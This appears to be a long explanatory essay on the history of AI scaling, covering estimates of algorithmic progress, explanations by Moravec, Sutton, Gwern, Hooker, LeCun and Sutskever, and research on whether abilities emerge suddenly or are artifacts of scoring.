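Companies rarely publish exactly how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders sometimes estimate it from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a low-precision estimate made this way. Such estimates aren't evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores, because they are derived from those scores.

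### What persisted and what changed

LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, wrote that deep learning rests on four simple ideas, the first being that simple parts can be assembled into complex functions. He also thought that the hardware and software available at each time had greatly influenced the research. Karpathy similarly wrote that the design, in broad outline, had not changed much in 33 years except in size.

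| | 1989 network | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9,760 | 175 billion |
| Training method | Gradient descent with backpropagation | Gradient descent with backpropagation |
| Input | 256 pixels | A sequence of tokens |
| Source of the right answers | People who labelled digits | The next token in the text |
| Passes through the data | 23 | Between less than one and 3.4, depending on the source |
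| Uses of each parameter | About 7 per digit | About 1 per token |
| Tasks | One | Many, described in the input |

Like AdamW, the optimizer LeCun's group used in 1989 gave each parameter its own step size, though it calculated the step differently.

Language models also use weight sharing. The 1989 network applied the same template at many positions in an image, and a Transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text. GPT-3 uses each parameter about once per token, or about 1,000 times in a 1,000-token passage. A Transformer's weight sharing is closer to that of Waibel's speech network than to that of the 1989 network, because Waibel's network also worked along a sequence.

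People and programs prepare the digits for the 1989 network and the text for a language model. Each network then learns its own features, without hand-designed detectors for strokes or grammar.

The source of the right answers used in training has changed more. A label for one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so the 7,291 labels in the 1989 training set carried at most about 24,000 bits, or 2.5 for each parameter. A person had to provide each additional label, whereas pretraining on text needs no labels. Post-training brings back some human judgment. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants.

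LeCun's group also designed its network for images, with 5 by 5 patches that wouldn't suit a sentence in which a pronoun refers to a name far away. Attention isn't limited to nearby inputs, and the same design can handle both text and images. Karpathy's small vision transformer shows that this flexibility is a disadvantage when data is scarce.

Developers of frontier language models no longer follow the 1989 principle of minimizing the number of parameters. They still have reason to limit a model's size, but to reduce the cost of training and running it rather than to avoid overfitting a few thousand examples.

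Karpathy considered the end of training a new network for each task the most important change. A few institutions with enormous computers were already training general models, and everyone else was adapting them. He imagined the same trends continuing for another 33 years. By 2055 networks would be about ten million times larger but otherwise much the same, and people would ask one huge network in plain English to do whatever they wanted. People began using AI this way much sooner, and by 2026 more than a billion people were using it, often by typing a request.

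### How fast methods have improved

Researchers usually measure the value of a better method by the compute it saves. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same loss, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. This lets researchers compare improvements in methods directly with bigger computers.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this gain from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They began with Chinchilla's formula and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. The loss in year Y is then

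L = A/N′^α + B/D′^β

N′ = N e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D′ = D e^(b(Y − Y₀))

where Y₀ is a starting year, and a and b are the rates of improvement. (They left out the constant term E in their main version because they could not estimate it well.) Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two rates add up. If better methods doubled the effective parameters every 24 months and the effective data every 12, the effective compute would double every 8.

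The compute needed to reach a given loss is estimated to have halved roughly every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that amounts to about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so on a logarithmic scale it accounts for slightly less than two thirds of the combined growth.

They also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement in prediction between particular pairs of models. Each factor's contribution depends on which others are already in place, so they averaged it over the possible orders of adding the factors. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, larger models and datasets account for 81% of the improvement and better methods for 19%. Across all the comparisons, they estimated that scale accounts for 60 to 95%.

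Ho and colleagues were cautious about the figure of 22,000. They found no gain of even 10,000 between any two models in their data. Methods and compute had grown together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and with their approach they couldn't tell better use of data from better data. They also warned that some inventions help only large models, while older designs can be more efficient than a Transformer at small sizes. They cited Karpathy's experiment as one source for this.

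### Methods that improve with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency by experiment. They removed modern features from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, multiplied to 21.7, but a network with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with none. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total came to less than 100.

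They then trained networks of several sizes and found that the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer widened as compute grew. A small difference between two power laws is enough to cause this. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−0.08 with an old method and as C^−0.10 with a new one, and the two are equal at 10¹⁴ FLOP. The old method matches the new one when

(C_old/10¹⁴)^0.08 = (C_new/10¹⁴)^0.10

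The gain is C_old/C_new, which works out as

gain = (C_new/10¹⁴)^0.25

The new method is therefore 10 times as efficient at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 100 times as efficient at 10²² FLOP, although nobody has improved it in between.

In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, to estimate the gains at that scale.

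| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's balance of size and data | 352 |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | About 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Most of the progress could therefore have come from these two changes, whose benefits grew as developers trained larger models, rather than from a steady stream of inventions. A Transformer without the main improvements since 2017 had almost the same exponent as a modern one.

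The weak point is that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions depend on budgets some five orders of magnitude larger. Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 estimate, called this a heroic extrapolation in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In the example above, changing the old method's exponent from 0.080 to 0.083 would cut the gain at 10²² FLOP from 100 to about 43. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two main changes still made up most of the gain when they varied the gap between the exponents by 25%. But they acknowledged that researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, which might do better with more tuning.

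Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the total gain has also changed a lot between versions. Their 2026 ICML version gave 6,930, about twice the figure in the revised paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses 21,400, from another version that covers a period ending in 2025. In that version, holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout reduced the gain to 155. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

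Forethought, a research organization, argues that the paper may understate the effect because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models as a fixed twofold gain. Two other studies found that the gain rises with compute, though they disagree about its size. One put it at 7-fold for 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20-fold for 10²⁰ FLOP.

Methods like these are hard to discover on small computers. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. It reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Judging by Karpathy's attempt, a researcher who invented the Transformer in 1989 and tried it on 7,291 digits would have had good reason to drop it.

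### Better data

Ho now thinks that almost all the earlier estimates were misleading, including his own. His 2024 model falsely assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that correcting this could make the estimated progress as much as nine times slower. Ho also doubts that new architectures can explain such fast progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet a tenfold improvement each year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2.

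Ho suspects that much of the difference comes from training data. Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages, but now they process text heavily and generate some of it with other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Ho also thinks better data is a better explanation for the past year's progress, because models improved a lot while training compute grew little.

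His own best guess is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about ten each year once post-training is included, with a likely range of 2 to 50. The guess is only loosely tied to evidence, and he found no public data good enough to measure progress in post-training.

### Dividing the credit

None of these studies begins before 2012, so Karpathy's experiment is the only evidence here for the first 23 years after LeCun's network. For later years, how much of the progress is credited to compute and how much to methods depends on the starting point, just as Karpathy's results depended on the order of his changes. Switching from an LSTM to a Transformer gains a factor of about 8 on a small compute budget and, if the extrapolation is right, several hundred after scaling up to the budgets of 2023. The extra gain requires both the Transformer and the added compute,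 so there is no natural way to credit it to just one of them.

The choice of baseline can even determine whether there seems to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, all built the same way. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, using the paper's fixed gain of 2.

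Over short periods, the measured gain from new methods depends much less on the compute budget used for the comparison. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3×. If the company tried its new methods at the 2025 budget, the old ones might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5×. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress over similarly short intervals, and he asks them to publish both numbers.

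## How researchers have explained the history

Studies of algorithmic progress try to estimate how much improvement came from more computing power and how much from better methods. They don't explain why the computing power became available when it did, or why neural networks made better use of it than other methods. Researchers have offered several explanations, some with forecasts that we can now check.

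### Moravec: ability waits for hardware

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that AI programs improve at the same rate as the computers available to researchers. He measured computer speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). To estimate how many MIPS would match a brain, he started with the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job.

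The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put it at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He checked this against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's computing power at chess was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but this is a weak check because nobody had measured how much he used.

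Moravec also chose to scale from the retina to the brain by volume. Scaling by neuron count would lower the requirement to a million MIPS, because by his own figures the brain has 100 billion neurons, only 1,000 times the retina's 100 million. Retinal neurons are small, so volume may be the fairer comparison. But computers were then doubling in power every year, so even a hundredfold error would move the date by less than seven years.

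| Moravec's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| The largest supercomputers pass 100 million MIPS by about 2008 | IBM's Roadrunner reached ten times that in 2008 |
| Cheap computers reach it in the 2020s | Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,599 gaming card of 2022, does about 83 trillion operations a second |
| Machines match people at everything by about 2050 | Still open |

The comparison is rough because the later machines count arithmetic operations instead of instructions, but Moravec's hardware dates were very good. His figure covers only running a mind, and training one takes far more computation. A machine doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 100 years to train GPT-3. Moravec partly foresaw this and suggested that factories would train programs on computers a thousand times as powerful as those in robots. Such a computer could train GPT-3 in five weeks but would need about 160 years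 to train Grok 4.

Moravec also used hardware to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. From 1960 to 1990 computers became vastly more powerful, but budgets shrank and more groups shared them, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. This explanation fits 1980s researchers' complaints about cost, but it fits LeCun's digit reader less well. Moravec thought that programs that learn from examples overtake hand-built ones at around 100 MIPS, yet LeCun's group trained its network in 1989 on a workstation rated at about 10 MIPS.

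Hans Moravec compared growing computer power to a flood rising over a landscape. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. By then, chatbots had been holding fluent conversations for years. Ordinary conversation was therefore easier for machines than research mathematics, which conflicts with Moravec's ordering unless talking by text is only a small part of social interaction.

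### Sutton: general methods win

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that programs built on search and learning are the ones that can exploit faster computers. He described a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and eventually a general method using much more computation overtakes their approach. Sutton argued that researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if computing power were fixed, even though it grows enormously over slightly more than the length of a project.

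His examples come from four fields:

| Field | Built-in knowledge | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Deep search |
| Go | Human strategy, to reduce search | Search, and learning from self-play |
| Speech | Words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning |
| Vision | Edges and other hand-designed features | Deep neural networks |

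Sutton's examples relied more on human knowledge than he suggested. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, but Moravec noted that its builders had also tuned its scoring of positions with grandmasters' help. Sutton wrote that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution expresses a human insight, that an object is the same wherever it appears. Using it is hard to reconcile with his advice, later in the essay, against building in ideas about space and symmetries.

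The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that people now used their ingenuity to design networks instead of features, and that convolutional networks work because their designers built in tolerance to shifts in an image. The 1998 digit results support him. LeNet-1 made fewer than half as many mistakes as a fully connected network with 300 times as many parameters.

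Sutton can reply that convolution was a short-term aid too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found in 2020 that a Transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images did worse than convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, but better after training on 300 million. This is the pattern Sutton described, but it took about 30 years to appear, and a researcher who had refused to use convolution in 1989 would have had nothing that worked. His lesson is therefore more useful to researchers who expect a thousandfold increase in computing power than to those who need a working cheque reader next year.

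Sutton does not regard language models as a clear case of his lesson. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that they use massive computation but also absorb much human knowledge by imitating text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, which is closer to the approach he favors, but they apply it to models that have already learned from human text.

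### The scaling hypothesis

In 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, prompted by GPT-3, made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, such as attention or convolution, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to predict varied data. Gwern attributed a weak form to DeepMind. In this form, researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of intelligence, such as memory or planning, and computing power helps them find the algorithms and then scale them up.

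The argument for the strong form concerns what a model still has to learn as its predictions improve. An untrained model needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. Learning letter frequencies reduces this to about 5 bits, vocabulary to 3 or 4, and grammar and common associations to about 2. People need about 0.7. A model that always gets "he" and "she" right saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses, although any reader notices the mistake. To save the last few tenths of a bit, a model must therefore learn most of what we call understanding, including cause and effect and tracking who is alive in a story.

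Gwern had long been unconvinced by this argument. He thought that training might need more text than exists, or that the network might keep memorizing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it learned new tasks from examples and its loss still followed the predicted curve.

He wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second comes from an OpenAI formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural-log units, GPT-2's loss was 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. The two models were also tested on different text. The correction doesn't weaken his argument, because it means that the new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction.

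His record as a forecaster is mixed. He doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race and thought Google and DeepMind lacked the vision to follow OpenAI. DeepMind trained a larger model the next year. But he also asked whether people would soon be discussing Transformers 100 times larger, trained on images and video as well as text, and used inside agents that learn thousands of tasks. In 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes" to that passage.

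These agents offer some evidence for each form of the hypothesis. Developers had to add reinforcement learning and new kinds of training data, which favours the weak form, but they added them to one general network instead of building a separate module for each ability, which favours the strong form. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, describes conditions that the strong form assumes. The training objective must keep rewarding a better model of the data, and the data must be almost endlessly complex yet still learnable. Handwritten digits fail the second condition, because a network that makes only 35 mistakes in 10,000 has almost nothing left to learn from them.

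The strong hypothesis, like Sutskever's 2014 slide, is hard to refute, because any failure might mean that the network was too small. Gwern admitted that he knew of nobody who had predicted where GPT-3's abilities would appear or could say what a further drop in loss would bring.

### The hardware lottery

Sutton and Gwern both treat the success of neural networks as a discovery about intelligence. Sara Hooker, then at Google, gave luck a larger role in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Her title refers to cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

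Her main example is the "lost decades" of neural networks. Most of their components existed by 1989, but ordinary processors move data to and from memory through a narrow channel, so they are poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications in a neural network. The special AI computers of the 1980s mostly ran logic languages such as Prolog and LISP. Graphics chips, designed for video games, later turned out to suit neural networks well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

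Hooker overstated one point when she wrote that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible". LeCun's group trained the seven-layer LeNet-5 on such a processor in 1998. The processors limited the size of networks far more than their depth. LeNet-5 was also among the best digit readers of its day without using graphics chips, so convolution had merits apart from its suitability for those chips.

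Hooker's suggested example of a loser in this lottery was capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. They ran acceptably on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialized for matrix multiplication. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on other hardware. Hooker acknowledged that this kind of question is hard to answer, which is the main weakness of her theory.

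*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that the influence runs both ways, because researchers can help design chips and can write algorithms for hardware that is not yet common. The Transformer's designers, for example, removed recurrence partly because it left graphics chips idle. Hardware influenced their choice, as Hooker would expect, but they deliberately designed the model to suit it.

### Smaller models that beat larger ones

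Hooker also doubted in 2020 that making networks bigger could continue to be worthwhile. She noted that one version of Google's Inception network had 41.1 million parameters, compared with its predecessor's 21.8 million, but accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 78.8% to 80%. A scaling law would predict about that much improvement, however. The error fell from 21.2% to 20%, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 0.09. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for the loss of language models, and companies have kept paying for gains of that size.

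Her later paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, has better evidence. Small recent models often beat much larger, older ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's account of the paper, Hooker found the same trend across two years of entries to a public ranking of open models.

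Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, though, and Llama-3 8B trained on much more text than Falcon did. The table uses the developers' published token counts and the corrected Chinchilla formula.

| | Llama-3 8B | Falcon 180B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 180 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
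| Predicted loss | 2.02 | 1.93 |

Llama had 22 times fewer parameters but only about five times less compute. The formula still predicts that Falcon would be the better model if their data and methods were equally good. Llama's success is therefore evidence for Hooker's claim that better data and training can outweigh compute. It doesn't show that compute has stopped helping, which would require comparing models of different sizes trained with the same methods.

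By February 2026 Hooker had raised $50 million for Adaption Labs, a company that aims to build models that adapt without expensive retraining. She said in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) that most labs would not quadruple the size of their models each year because "we're seeing saturation in the architecture". She may well be right about model size, since OpenAI has stopped increasing compute as steeply as it once did. Saturation is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's pretraining loss, which has recently been falling faster.

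Scaling may also face a commercial limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that scaling relationships have held over six orders of magnitude of model size but predict technical measures rather than usefulness. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

### LeCun's doubts

Yann LeCun, whose group's 1989 networks are an early version of the recipe, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. These systems learn to predict what will happen in the physical world, including the results of their own actions. He said again in November 2026 that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, according to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) from the Chinese technology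 site IT之家.

LeCun has often supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each has received roughly as much data as a child takes in through the eyes in four years. The training text amounts to most of the text on the internet, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it.

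The obvious objection is that bytes are a poor measure of information, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text is a compressed record of what people thought worth writing down. A second objection is that children born blind also grow up intelligent. LeCun replies to the first that redundancy is what lets a system learn without labels, because it makes one part of the data predictable from another.

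In talks from 2023 onwards he also argued that errors must accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a severe test of this argument because it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At a fatal error rate of one in a million per line, the chance of finishing would be about one in 24 million. The argument fails because mistakes need not be fatal when a model can run a proof checker, find its errors and try again.

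People dispute how much this shows about language models alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another longstanding sceptic, stressed in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months, and that current AI could not have done it unaided. It was a collaboration, as he says, but sceptics and forecasters had not expected even that so soon. According to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the forecasters' date had been 2035 just a week earlier.

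LeCun had already narrowed his claim by then. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026) reports that in Seoul in October, he granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But he said that a teenager learns to drive in hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. The mathematical results of 2026 don't contradict this narrower claim. The slow progress of robots doesn't prove it either, since the lack of training data may be holding them back more than the lack of a new design. His remark about text alone no longer describes the leading models, which also learn from images and from practice at tasks.

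### Sutskever and the end of pretraining

Ilya Sutskever's change of mind attracted more attention, because he had promised in 2014 that size would guarantee success. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining "as we know it" would end. He argued that data was running short, since computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He suggested that pretraining might be succeeded by agents, artificially generated data, or more computation at the time of answering.

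In November 2025, in another interview with Patel, he said that researchers looked for ideas from 2012 to 2020, then scaled up one that worked from 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas research might produce nothing. He doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything, since models generalize much worse than people do, and he expected a return to research, this time with big computers.

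Pretraining continued in 2026, and OpenAI's results show that it was still improving. Sutskever's prediction could still be defended, though, because he said only that pretraining "as we know it" would end. Developers now train partly on text generated by other models, which he listed as one response to scarce data.

His own company, Safe Superintelligence, relies on computing power as well as research. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported its deal for Nvidia's latest hardware. It had raised $7 billion by August, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close. Until the company shows results, no one can tell whether its ideas make better use of Nvidia's hardware than its rivals' do.

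### The projects that histories leave out

Nearly all of these explanations draw on systems that worked. Suppose companies start 100 very large projects and five succeed. A historian who studies only those five will find that a big investment came before every success, and may conclude that scale works, although the other 95 projects failed. To learn what scale contributes, the historian would also need to study the failures and know how often small projects succeed.

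Some large-scale efforts failed. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s built parallel computers for logic programs, and Thinking Machines, which made the massively parallel Connection Machine, went bankrupt. Accounts of 2012 usually lead with AlexNet, although Google's cat network of that year had more connections, about a billion, and trained on far more processors. The cat network learned from unlabelled images by a method that few people use now.

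Sutskever's explanation of the delay has the same problem. In a remark that Gwern quotes, he said that the ideas were all there, but that researchers lacked labelled data, computing power and the conviction that combining them would work. The builders of the Fifth Generation computers also had conviction, but their project fell short of its goals, and interviewers ask for explanations from people who succeeded.

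The word "large" can also mislead readers of old papers. LeCun's group described its 1989 networks as large, and one of them had 2,578 parameters. Google's "large language models" of 2007 were tables of word counts. Many early believers in large networks meant networks that would now fit in a small file, and some, like LeCun's group, were trying to reduce the number of parameters.

Sociologists have studied how researchers' interests shape such stories. For *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Mikel Olazaran interviewed people from both sides of the dispute over Rosenblatt's perceptron. He found that neural network researchers already knew about many of the limits that Minsky and Papert described. The belief that their book had ruled out neural networks took hold while researchers in symbolic AI, which relies on explicitly programmed rules,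 were winning the field's funding and positions. The story later helped neural network researchers too, because it made backpropagation look like the answer to the one major objection to their work.

In *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières used interviews and citations between papers to trace the same rivalry up to the deep learning boom. They describe the return of neural networks as a change in what researchers ask a computer to do. Symbolic programmers gave the machine rules and expected answers, while neural network researchers gave it examples and expected it to find the rules. This helps to explain why the two groups could disagree about whether the same benchmark result was progress. Citations measure influence, but we can't learn from them whether a network with more parameters would have worked in 1995.

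Forecasts written in advance avoid some of this bias, because nobody could adjust them to fit the outcome. That is the best reason to take Moravec's hardware dates seriously. Selection still affects them, though, since many people in the 1990s published dates for intelligent machines, and we still read Moravec partly because his held up.

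## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

The loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, but some of their abilities seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. Such a jump could be in the score alone or in the underlying skill. Either way, it wouldn't show that the ability needs a minimum amount of training compute.

### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collected three examples of sudden improvement. The first was three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. The second was MMLU, the 57-subject exam on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing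 scores 25%, while the full model, with 280 billion, reached 60%. The third was a family of Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that solved the problem improved very little over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's abilities to predicting the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to forecast than the temperature on a given day. A model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, and addition problems make up a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from useless to good at addition with hardly any effect on the average. The researchers worried that harmful abilities could appear in the same way.

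Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, supplied the definition of an emergent ability that later papers have argued over. They looked for tasks on which a family of models scores no better than chance up to some size and then clearly beats it, and they found dozens. The table gives the smallest model in each family that beat chance. (LaMDA and PaLM were Google language models.)

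| Task | Family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion | 10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

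The figures in the last column are upper limits, because the families had few large models. There was no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and no Gopher model between 7 and 280 billion. A model in one of these gaps might also have beaten chance, and performance might have risen gradually between two points that a graph joins with a steep line.

Wei's results are also strong evidence against a fixed minimum of compute for each ability. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to start doing the same arithmetic. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did little better than chance despite having more parameters and more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM may have benefited from better training data, with more computer code and more languages, and from splitting numbers into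 single digits. Nobody had tested these explanations separately because it would have cost too much.

Later methods also brought some abilities to smaller models. Wei had earlier found that training a model on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at 68 billion. Another group soon produced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and people rated its answers above those of much larger models. Wei and colleagues wrote that they weren't claiming any ability requires a specific scale.

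When a model fails at a task, you can't tell from its score alone whether the design is wrong or the model is just too small. GPT-3 failed at the word-meaning task, and OpenAI's researchers suspected its design, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. They proposed a model in which tokens could also draw on later ones. PaLM then succeeded at the task with the same kind of design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

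### How scoring can create a jump

A ten-token answer that earns credit only if every token is right works like the ten-step problem described earlier, again assuming errors are independent.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

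The number of wrong tokens falls by about half at each step, while the score in the last column rises from almost zero to more than half. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would have about a 90% chance of getting none right, so a researcher would probably conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps arise this way. If the loss per token is L, the model gets a single token right with probability e^(−L), and it gets all n tokens of an answer right with probability

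P ≈ e^(−nL)

A model therefore often gets whole n-token answers right only when its loss per token falls to around 1/n, at which point it gets 37% of them right. In Ganguli's addition example, with three digits to get right, scores of 8% and 80% correspond to about 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. That is still a large improvement, but much smaller than the tenfold rise in the score.

The group tested the idea in three ways. They first gave two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions to the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. When they counted how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. They also wrote more test questions, enough to show that even the smallest model did better than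 chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

Next they examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. BIG-Bench used 39 scores, and at most five of these showed a jump. Two scores accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed. One gives credit only if the output matches the right answer exactly. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.45 to 0.55 changes this score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared distance of that probability from 1, changes only from 0.30 to 0.20. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped, its Brier score improved smoothly.

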